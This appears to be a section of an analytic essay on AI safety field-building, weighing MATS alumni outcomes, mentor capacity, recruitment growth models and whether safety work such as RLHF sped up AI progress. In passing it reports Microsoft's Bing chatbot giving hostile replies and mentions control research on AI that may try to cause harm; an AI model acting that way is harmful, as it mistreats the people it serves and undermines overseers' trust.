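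MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Its analysis covers 106 people from the fourth programme onwards, and its table lists about 101 of them, or 95 percent, at AI safety organizations. The written summary of the same data gives 50 to 80 percent or more, so the categories must be loosely defined. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to respond.

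This survey also asked how MATS had helped. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Better skills make a person more useful to the field, but a stronger CV mostly helps its owner beat other applicants, which doesn't increase the number of people in the field when jobs are scarce.

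| Group | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes, surveyed in 2024 | 72 (46% response) | 49% in alignment or control jobs, 29% independent |
| MATS, fourth programme onwards, surveyed in 2025 | 106 (opt-in) | about 95% at AI safety organizations |
| MATS, everyone trained before 2025 | programme's own count | 80% working on AI safety |
| Nine fellowships, from LinkedIn profiles | 647 | about 80% still in AI safety (preliminary) |
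| AI Safety Camp, three online camps | 101 | 21% newly published on AI, 8% plausibly changed direction |

The third row comes from a fundraising message by Kidd, and the fourth from an outsider's attempt to answer the same question. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* collected profiles of people from MATS, GovAI and seven other programmes that could lead directly to a job. Its 80 percent figure relies on AI tools and quick judgements about who counts, and the dataset covers only the third to half of alumni who mention the fellowship online. A commenter pointed out that MATS reports 446 alumni while the dataset contains 218. People who have left the field may be less likely to list the fellowship, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

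The same dataset shows how much the programmes' totals overlap. Of the 647 people, 139 had done at least one other fellowship.

None of these percentages is adjusted for people who were already in the field. BlueDot Impact did record how many were for its 2022 course, which made 342 offers and cost about £440 per student. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* estimates that 18 of those students were already working on AI safety when the course accepted them. BlueDot then searched for each student online to see who worked on it later. The numbers before and after the course can therefore be compared, although some of the other students might have entered the field without it.

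Sam Holton led an evaluation of AI Safety Camp. Of 101 participants, 21 had no publications before the camp but later published on AI or AI safety, not counting their camp projects. Eight of those 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related subject. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. Holton estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants became safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The directors of the firm that did the evaluation disclosed that they had attended the camp.

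An extra place at MATS costs $40,800, so MATS could not match the other programme's price per new recruit even if all its fellows were new recruits. But MATS takes people who are further along and tries to speed them up, and Holton could not compare the quality of the researchers the two programmes produce. The drop from 21 to eight is the more useful result, because it shows that more than half of an apparent success rate disappeared when somebody checked what the participants had been doing before.

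### The organizations they started

Kidd says that a tenth of the people MATS trained before 2025 have founded an AI safety organization or team. If about 200 of its 446 alumni trained in 2025, a tenth of the rest is around 25 founders, and fewer organizations, since founders often work in pairs. MATS names Apollo, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs as organizations its alumni founded.

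The six organizations employ a small share of the field's staff. Apollo's 19 people are about 3 percent of the 600 or so technical staff in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. If the other five each had about nine people, the average for that list, all six together would employ roughly a tenth. That is probably too high, because a few large company teams raise the average and Theorem only launched in 2025. The share would be lower still if the field has 2,000 to 4,000 people, as Kidd thinks.

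Other programmes claim some of the same organizations, including Apollo. AI Safety Camp's organizers list two founders and four employees of Apollo among their alumni, along with a founder of Leap Labs and a founder of BlueDot Impact.

Kidd plays down his own part in this, writing in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he gave one short talk in each programme and invited interested people to chat, and that most of the founders were probably interested already. In the podcast he describes Hobbhahn as one of the rare people for whom a programme's main job is to avoid hindering them. Hobbhahn, however, thinks Apollo almost certainly needed MATS. Both could be right if he needed the co-founders he met there rather than the training.

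People in the field also disagree about who should found organizations. Commenting on Kidd's article, Nanda could hardly think of one that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. One reader raised Apollo as a possible counterexample. Another suggested its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, as the experienced co-founder, but a third replied that Akin's record showed no previous work on AI safety. Kidd reminded Nanda that Nanda himself had little mentoring experience and relatively few papers when MATS first approached him. If Apollo and Nanda are typical, the early members' most valuable recruits may have looked unremarkable when they joined, which makes it hard to seek out more people like them.

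### How many people a mentor can train

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it had around 120 places and 100 mentors. That is about 18 applicants per place and 1.2 fellows per mentor.

MATS has plenty of willing mentors but too few that its selection committee thinks are good enough. According to the current version of Kidd's article, applications from mentors are growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, compared with 1.8 for fellows. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in the summer of 2022 but only 27 percent for the winter of 2026. There is some reason to be selective, since alumni in the 2024 survey got the least from mentors who had very little time or little mentoring experience.

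MATS now runs three programmes a year, each lasting ten to twelve weeks. A mentor who took 1.2 fellows in each would train between three and four people a year, but would supervise less than one full-time person on average. By contrast, Kidd says that some managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Most of these employees already know how to do research, which is why the companies hire them.

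Employers therefore look for proof that a candidate can work alone. In its late-2025 interviews with employers and funders, MATS found that the strongest evidence is having worked with someone the employer trusts. A fellowship provides this by letting a known researcher watch a newcomer for three months. Some employers wanted four-week trials instead, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. These trials would help employers choose among trained people but would not train more people.

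A simple model shows what this does to compounding. Suppose each senior researcher trains *m* newcomers a year, a share *q* of them eventually become senior, and this takes *d* years. Ignoring departures, the number of senior researchers settles into growth at a continuous rate *r* that satisfies

*r* = *m* × *q* × e^(−*rd*)

| Newcomers trained per senior researcher per year | Share who become senior | Years to become senior | Growth in senior researchers per year |
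|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3 | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 18% |
| 1 | 40% | 3 | 24% |
| 3 | 20% | 3 | 31% |

The formula does not include the number of applicants, so ten times as many would speed up growth only if they allowed better selection and raised *q*. In this example, the share of people who become senior matters more than the time they take, so a programme that keeps its best people longer could increase growth more than one that trains them faster.

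This changes who has a large multiplier. When a field has empty places, anyone who persuades a friend to join adds a researcher. When 18 people compete for each place, a recruit who gets in keeps somebody else out. If that person would have been 80 percent as productive and now does something else, the recruiter has added a fifth of a researcher. Someone who becomes a good mentor adds more than one place per programme, and someone who founds an organization adds jobs. The feedback exponent therefore falls towards zero for recruiting but can stay high for supervising.

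The few people who could supervise anyone in 2014 had an advantage that later recruiters lack, though they also had few applicants. Many people turned away today are capable. Kidd writes that some applicants MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who can't find a better option. He suggests that rejected applicants do a computer science PhD or work at an ordinary technology company, but admits this can be deeply unsatisfying for people who expect powerful AI soon.

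AI could tighten the limit. The interviewees told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, who often accept bad code without noticing. A senior researcher with a spare hour now has to choose between mentoring a newcomer and directing a team of AI agents, and the agents will often produce more that week.

### Do prolific mentors train prolific mentors?

The exponential formula assumes that recruits recruit at the same rate as the people who brought them in. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) tested something close to this on mathematicians. It used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, which records who supervised whom as far back as 1637, and focused on 7,259 people who graduated between 1900 and 1960.

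They found that the data fitted two groups. Some mathematicians could supervise throughout their careers and trained about ten students each, while the rest averaged fewer than one. Those averages showed no systematic change over the 60 years, but the share of people in the prolific group swung widely with the world wars, the Cold War and increases in academic funding. Mathematics gained trainees because more people got posts that let them supervise, not because each supervisor took on more. AI safety seems to be in a similar position, which again favors people who create posts.

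To test whether students took after their supervisors, Malmgren and colleagues compared the real academic family tree with 1,000 random ones that kept everyone's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had supervised whom. If students simply inherited their supervisors' habits, the students of prolific mentors would have trained more people than expected by chance.

Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people went on to train 37 percent more students than expected. Among students of mentors who trained ten or more, those who graduated in the first third of the mentor's career trained 29 percent more students than expected, while those who graduated in the last third trained 31 percent fewer. Relative to expectation, the early graduates trained almost twice as many people as the late ones.

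One explanation is that busy mentors spend less time on each student as their careers go on. Amaral took this view when Northwestern University announced the study, calling the results a reminder of "the limits of human effort". Another explanation, which the study can't rule out, is that ambitious students seek out future stars early while less ambitious ones prefer established names. Mentors who expand quickly would weaken their own chains under the first explanation, but under the second the mentor's attention makes no difference.

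Either way, the finding is evidence against a constant rate of recruitment across generations. It may be mildly good news for AI safety so far, because nearly all of the field's mentors are still early in their careers. But the comparison is loose, since a mathematics doctorate takes years and a MATS fellowship takes about three months. A mentor who takes on dozens of fellows in a few years might also reach the unfavorable part of the pattern much sooner than a mathematician would.

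Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi's later study, *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, covers tens of thousands of scientists in many fields from 1960 onwards. It found that mentorship is associated with a better chance of celebrated research and of election to the National Academy of Science, and that trainees have the most impact when they are intellectually independent of their mentors. A programme that places newcomers on their mentors' existing projects may therefore fill jobs well without producing many people who start new lines of research. Employers told MATS that they currently want researchers who can run experiments quickly on established questions, but most of the technical organizations expected people who create new approaches to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

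### Early and late arrivals

In the comments on Kidd's article, someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes thought the average quality of participants had gone down slightly. Fewer people in the eighth had been impressive, though the fourth had also contained more who were very weak. Another commenter suggested that quality had fallen because the first programmes could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, leaving later ones to choose from newer converts.

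If so, early recruiters had a one-time advantage, because they drew on enthusiasts who had accumulated over a decade, while today's recruiters depend on each year's new arrivals. Ryan Carey noticed the same effect on a smaller scale when he ran out of friends to persuade.

In late 2025 a researcher who had entered the field in the late 2010s made the much stronger claim that the best thinkers on AI safety are still disproportionately people who were around very early. On this view, people who need a softened message or respectable company before they join seldom think clearly about the problem, and it would be better to look for a few exceptional people than to recruit widely. The researcher admitted needing a lot of social reassurance before joining.

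The pattern has other possible explanations. The earliest members set the terms in which the field thinks, so they naturally seem the most fluent in them. They have also had longer to build a reputation, and weak early members have mostly been forgotten. Arriving early can also be luck. Another participant in the discussion counted about a dozen people from a single college between 2017 and 2020 who now work full time on AI safety, which looks more like friends influencing each other than like a dozen people reaching the same conclusion independently. Two of the four recent arrivals whom the critic of wide recruiting singled out for respect, Hobbhahn and Hoogland, came through MATS.

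In November 2017, Cotton-Barratt raised a more moderate version of the same worry in a foreword he added to his paper on movement growth. He wrote that the paper had left out the fact that larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination. Together with diminishing returns, this could mean that doubling a movement's size produces substantially less than double the value. People also differ in how much they can contribute, so the ideal might be to include as many as possible of those who are very well placed to help, and few others.

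The time lost to coordination grows with the size of the field. Suppose every 100 newcomers take up 1 percent of each existing member's working time, through extra meetings, applications to read and papers to sift. In a field of 1,100 people, the 100 newcomers add 100 researcher-years of work a year and take away 11. In a field of 5,000 they take away 50, so newcomers who are half as productive as the existing members add nothing overall. The 1 percent is invented, but any fixed loss of time per member would eventually have this effect as the field grew.

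Shlegeris told Bergal that MATS had been involved in a huge amount of AI safety research that he was happy existed. He has supervised people who came through the programme and hired at least one of them, so he has seen its results closely and also benefits from them. His view is consistent with the claim about early arrivals. Even if nearly all the best thinkers came early, later recruits could still have done a great deal of useful work that the early ones had no time for.

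But the quality of recruits changes what a multiplier is worth. An early researcher-year with a multiplier of 5, near the top of the plausible range, leads to four later ones. If the later years are as good as the original, the total is worth five early years. If each is worth a tenth as much, the total is worth 1.4. Research managers who have worked with both generations could judge which figure is closer to the truth by rating early and late recruits on the same kind of work without knowing when each joined.

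## Recruits who speed up AI, and the trade against time

Some of the people an early researcher brings into the field end up doing capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful and may shorten the time left for safety work. These recruits also train and hire others, so their effect can multiply. Anyone who credits an early researcher with many later years of safety work should also count the capabilities work that came through the same chain of recruits.

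### Where trained people go

The best data come from MATS, whose 2024 alumni survey found one of 72 respondents (1.4 percent) working on capabilities. MATS had first published 7 percent, based on five people, but two of them had not finished the programme in the period the survey covered and two others had answered too late. Including the two late answers would give 3 out of 74 (4.1 percent), but MATS thought that figure would mislead because it left out other alumni who had also answered late.

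The survey relied on alumni to describe their own work, and fewer than half replied. In March 2026, Ryan Kidd reported a ratio of 8 to 1 between alumni in safety jobs and alumni in capabilities jobs, based on data that follow alumni over time. The equivalent ratio in the survey was 35 to 1, or 56 to 1 if independent researchers count as safety staff. If about 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety or security, as MATS reports, Kidd's ratio means about 10 percent work on capabilities.

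Both ratios measure where people went, but the harm depends on where they would have gone otherwise. In 2023 MATS argued that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject and only a tenth were undergraduates. It also paid much less than an industry internship and advertised mainly through AI safety networks, to put off people who just wanted a career in AI. If MATS is right, most fellows who take capabilities jobs would have taken them anyway, and some who take safety jobs would otherwise have worked on capabilities. But one alumnus told MATS that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and was unsure whether the change was for the better.

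The ratios also depend on what counts as a safety job. Alumni on the safety teams of AI companies generally described their work as alignment, though some also ticked capabilities. One critic, commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, worried that much of this research makes today's models reliable enough to sell without solving the harder problem of controlling much smarter ones. Companies might then always deploy models slightly beyond the point where the methods work. On the most extreme version of this argument, which the critic no longer believed, many of the eight safety jobs would belong on the other side of the ratio.

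### How many capabilities researchers offset one safety researcher

In 2023, MATS estimated that adding one typical fellow to safety work was worth adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers worked in areas such as image generation, which have little to do with dangerous AI, and that safety had more easy problems left. Kidd has since raised the figure to about 100, though he said 10 "isn't crazy".

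A simple model can produce both of his numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the round figures that another commenter made up for the same discussion. If AI arrives after a fixed amount of capabilities work, the time left is inversely proportional to the number of capabilities researchers. The safety work done by then is proportional to

safety researchers / capabilities researchers

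One more safety researcher raises this ratio by 0.1 percent, and ten more capabilities researchers lower it by the same amount, so the break-even figure is 10 capabilities researchers per safety researcher. If computing power drives most of the progress, and 10 percent more researchers would speed AI up by only 1 percent, the break-even figure is 100.

In the commenter's example, MATS sends 500 people into safety research and 500 into capabilities research, which lowers the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher from ten to seven. In the simple model, the field then does 43 percent more safety work before AI arrives, even though AI arrives about 5 percent sooner.

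With eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, MATS does far better than any of these break-even figures require. The same holds for a whole chain of recruits. If early work led to 1,000 extra researcher-years of safety work, that ratio implies 125 researcher-years of capabilities work, which 10,000 researchers would do in under five days. Nobody knows the ratio for people who joined in the early 2010s, but even at one to one, the chain would have added only about five weeks of the industry's work.

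These estimates are for typical researchers. A chain of recruits could still do great harm if it included a few people who changed the course of the industry, or produced an idea that did.

### Who gets blamed for the AI companies

Founders of AI companies are the obvious candidates for recruits who sped up AI. In March 2026, a commenter on the same article wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all owed their existence, in a loose sense, to capacity-building aimed at existential risk. The commenter thought capacity-building has probably been strongly net negative so far if those companies count, though it wasn't clear that they should.

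A reader had already made the charge in a comment on Akash's post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, writing that the AI safety community "has created the AGI race". As evidence, the reader said that ChatGPT had given people a compelling reason to invest heavily in AI, and that a professor at Peking University had just called on China to go all in to beat the United States.

The companies' origins give the charge some support. OpenAI's founders talked about the dangers of advanced AI when they started it in 2015, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI wanting to put more weight on safety. But a founder's motives don't show how much later a similar company would have appeared without them.

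Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The same early work produced a community known for worrying about AI long before it was fashionable, and for doing so out of altruism. People around the world now draw on its ideas when deciding what to do about AI. Habryka thought this might outweigh the harm from the acceleration, but he still found it "pretty plausible" that capacity-building had been strongly net negative.

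Another participant largely agreed with Habryka's reasons but was more optimistic. They thought a world without the movement would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them, and doubted that slower progress would have given society much time to prepare. AI also now attracts so much money for other reasons that new programmes probably speed it up much less than early ones may have.

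Habryka's demand for equal treatment also affects the multiplier. The feedback model treats the chatbot boom as an outside cause, so early members get only part of the credit for the safety researchers it attracted. If early members helped create the companies that caused the boom, they were partly responsible for it, and the feedback exponent should be closer to 1. A critic who blames them for ChatGPT should therefore also give them a larger multiplier.

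Habryka also expects some programmes to be very good for the world and others very bad, a difference he thought the total doesn't show. His rough test was that bad programmes mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for gaining power themselves, while good ones put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. He was willing to make predictions about whole classes of programme, but expected many individual programmes to turn out the opposite way.

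MATS is difficult to place on Habryka's test, which looks at the employer's incentives instead of the job title. Its mentors include staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a fellow who joins a safety team at one of them counts towards the eight in Kidd's ratio. Someone else in the discussion said it would be a plus if recent recruiting had produced few new employees for the AI companies.

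Bergal also prefers to judge programmes one at a time. In the appendix to her article, she lists harms other than acceleration, such as misrepresenting key ideas to the public, alienating people who would have been sympathetic, and giving influence to people who make the field worse. Her best guess is that the work of groups focused on global catastrophic risks has been very positive overall, even after counting what Sam Bankman-Fried did. She says the article doesn't try to answer the arguments against this view.

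### What 50 early researcher-years are worth in months

Extra researchers and lost time can be compared by measuring both in researcher-years. Suppose early field-building added 50 researcher-years of work, and the field has 1,100 people when transformative AI arrives. The field would then do about 92 researcher-years of work a month.

If the 50 researcher-years led to no further work, the final field could replace them in 17 days. With the multiplier of 20 from the earlier full-feedback example, they are equivalent to 1,000 researcher-years, or about 11 months of the final field's work. If the feedback exponent is 0.5, the multiplier is 4.5 and they are equivalent to about 224 researcher-years, or 2.4 months. Counting only research time, early field-building was worthwhile if it brought AI forward by less time than the final field would need to replace the early work and the work it led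 to.

The estimate of 2.4 months is slightly too high because the multiplier of 4.5 applies to small additions, and 50 researcher-years would double the work of a field that had done only 50. Solving the feedback equation for an addition of that size gives 194 researcher-years, or 2.1 months.

The answer also depends on how many people are working during the lost months.

| Multiplier | Researcher-years gained | Months of work for 400 people | Months of work for 1,100 people | Months of work for 3,000 people |
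|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 4.5 | 224 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 30 | 11 | 4 |

The middle case uses McAleese's count for 2025, and the last column uses the midpoint of Kidd's range of 2,000 to 4,000. The last column somewhat understates the value of early work, because a larger final field would also have done more total work, which raises the multiplier whenever there is some feedback.

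The column for 400 people, the size of the field in 2022, matters if the early members sped up the chatbot boom. If ChatGPT and everything after it had come a year later, the field would have gained another year at roughly its 2022 size, not at 1,100 people. Kidd similarly said on The Cognitive Revolution that a delay of one or two years would have produced an insignificant amount of extra safety research because the field was so small. On this view, 224 researcher-years make up for almost seven months of acceleration.

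### How much sooner AI may have come

Most of the published numbers are about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop it as a way to make AI do what people want, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT.

Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He expected safety research to account for only a small part of progress in capabilities, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have left an overhang, an easy improvement that somebody could later make all at once.

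Habryka disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought the chatbot would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on written examples of good conversations. One commenter attributed the excitement mainly to a free and convenient chat window. Another had tested an earlier OpenAI model in conversation, found it unimpressive, and noticed the improvement on the day ChatGPT came out.

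A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka thought this supported his view, because an outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained the chatbot without RLHF. If so, the next best method had produced something he considered commercially unviable. But Bing was only one product, and Microsoft might have released it too early for other reasons.

The two disagreed less about the amount of money than they first seemed to. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano said he would probably accept that. Christiano guessed that this increase would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted a single year. He estimated that the ChatGPT release brought it forward by one to four weeks overall.

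Habryka thought these dollars did three to five times as much damage as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of them went directly towards general intelligence. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when it reached 100 million users in two months. Applying both adjustments to Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks gives roughly one to three and a half months. Neither of them did this calculation, and it leaves out the small chance, which Habryka took seriously, that ChatGPT made the race between companies much worse.

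Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is well below the 2.4 months that early field-building gained at a multiplier of 4.5. The higher range includes 2.4 months. However, early members of the safety field caused only part of ChatGPT's success, so they deserve only part of the blame for the speed-up under either estimate. Kidd was unsure whether RLHF had sped up AI unnecessarily, but he believed someone else would soon have developed it.

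The charge about the companies involves much more than one product release, and nobody in the March 2026 exchange estimated how many months it amounts to. To be consistent, a critic who holds early members responsible for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic should also credit them with most of the field's later growth, which implies a multiplier near 20 and a gain of about 11 months. Early field-building would then be a net loss of research time only if the three companies brought AI forward by more than 11 months. That is plausible for companies that have set the pace for a decade, but much less so if other companies would have filled their places within a few months.

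### When a month is worth more or less than its researcher-years

Converting researchers into months assumes that many people working briefly can replace a few people working for longer. But some steps have to follow one another, as Ord pointed out in 2014. Suppose a safe design needs 24 months of steps that nobody can speed up, plus 2,200 researcher-years of work that people can divide. A field of 1,100 people would take 48 months. Adding 110 people would save 2.2 months, half of what they would save if people could divide all the work. If AI arrives in under 24 months, no number of extra people could finish the design in time.

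MATS accepts this trade openly. Since 2022 it has tried to get as many people working in parallel as its mentors and applicants allow, but it considers slower, sequential research wiser if there is more time. Kidd thinks AI might eventually do decades of technical work in a short period by working faster and running many copies at once. That would make lost months easier to replace, provided people could trust the AI systems that did the research.

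Other research had to wait for better models. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers could not have done research on control, which aims to keep AI safe even if it is trying to cause harm, without models as capable as the recent ones. The first interesting experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge, also had to wait. If ChatGPT had come out later, researchers would have spent more time with models that were too weak for these experiments. The time between the arrival of useful models and the arrival of dangerous ones matters most to them, so speeding up the last two years loses more research than bringing the whole sequence forward.

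This argument doesn't fully justify building the most advanced models. Much interpretability research uses open models well behind the best ones, and Kidd doesn't think that work requires anyone to build more advanced systems. But he thinks research on how weaker models can supervise stronger ones probably needs newer systems. He also believes AI companies compete to build the most advanced models mainly to make money.

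Governments could also use an extra year to write and test rules. Kidd hopes for an international agreement to introduce artificial general intelligence slowly, over perhaps ten years. He expects an early arrival to be more dangerous partly because it leaves less time for policy. If policy does more than research to prevent a disaster, losing a month does more harm than losing the 92 researcher-years of work it represents.

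Delay could also lose lives, because about 60 million people die each year and advanced AI might cure many of the diseases that kill them. But even if AI ended all deaths on arrival, a year's delay that lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points would save more of the people alive today than it lost. The threshold is lower if AI would prevent fewer deaths, and far lower for anyone who also counts future generations.
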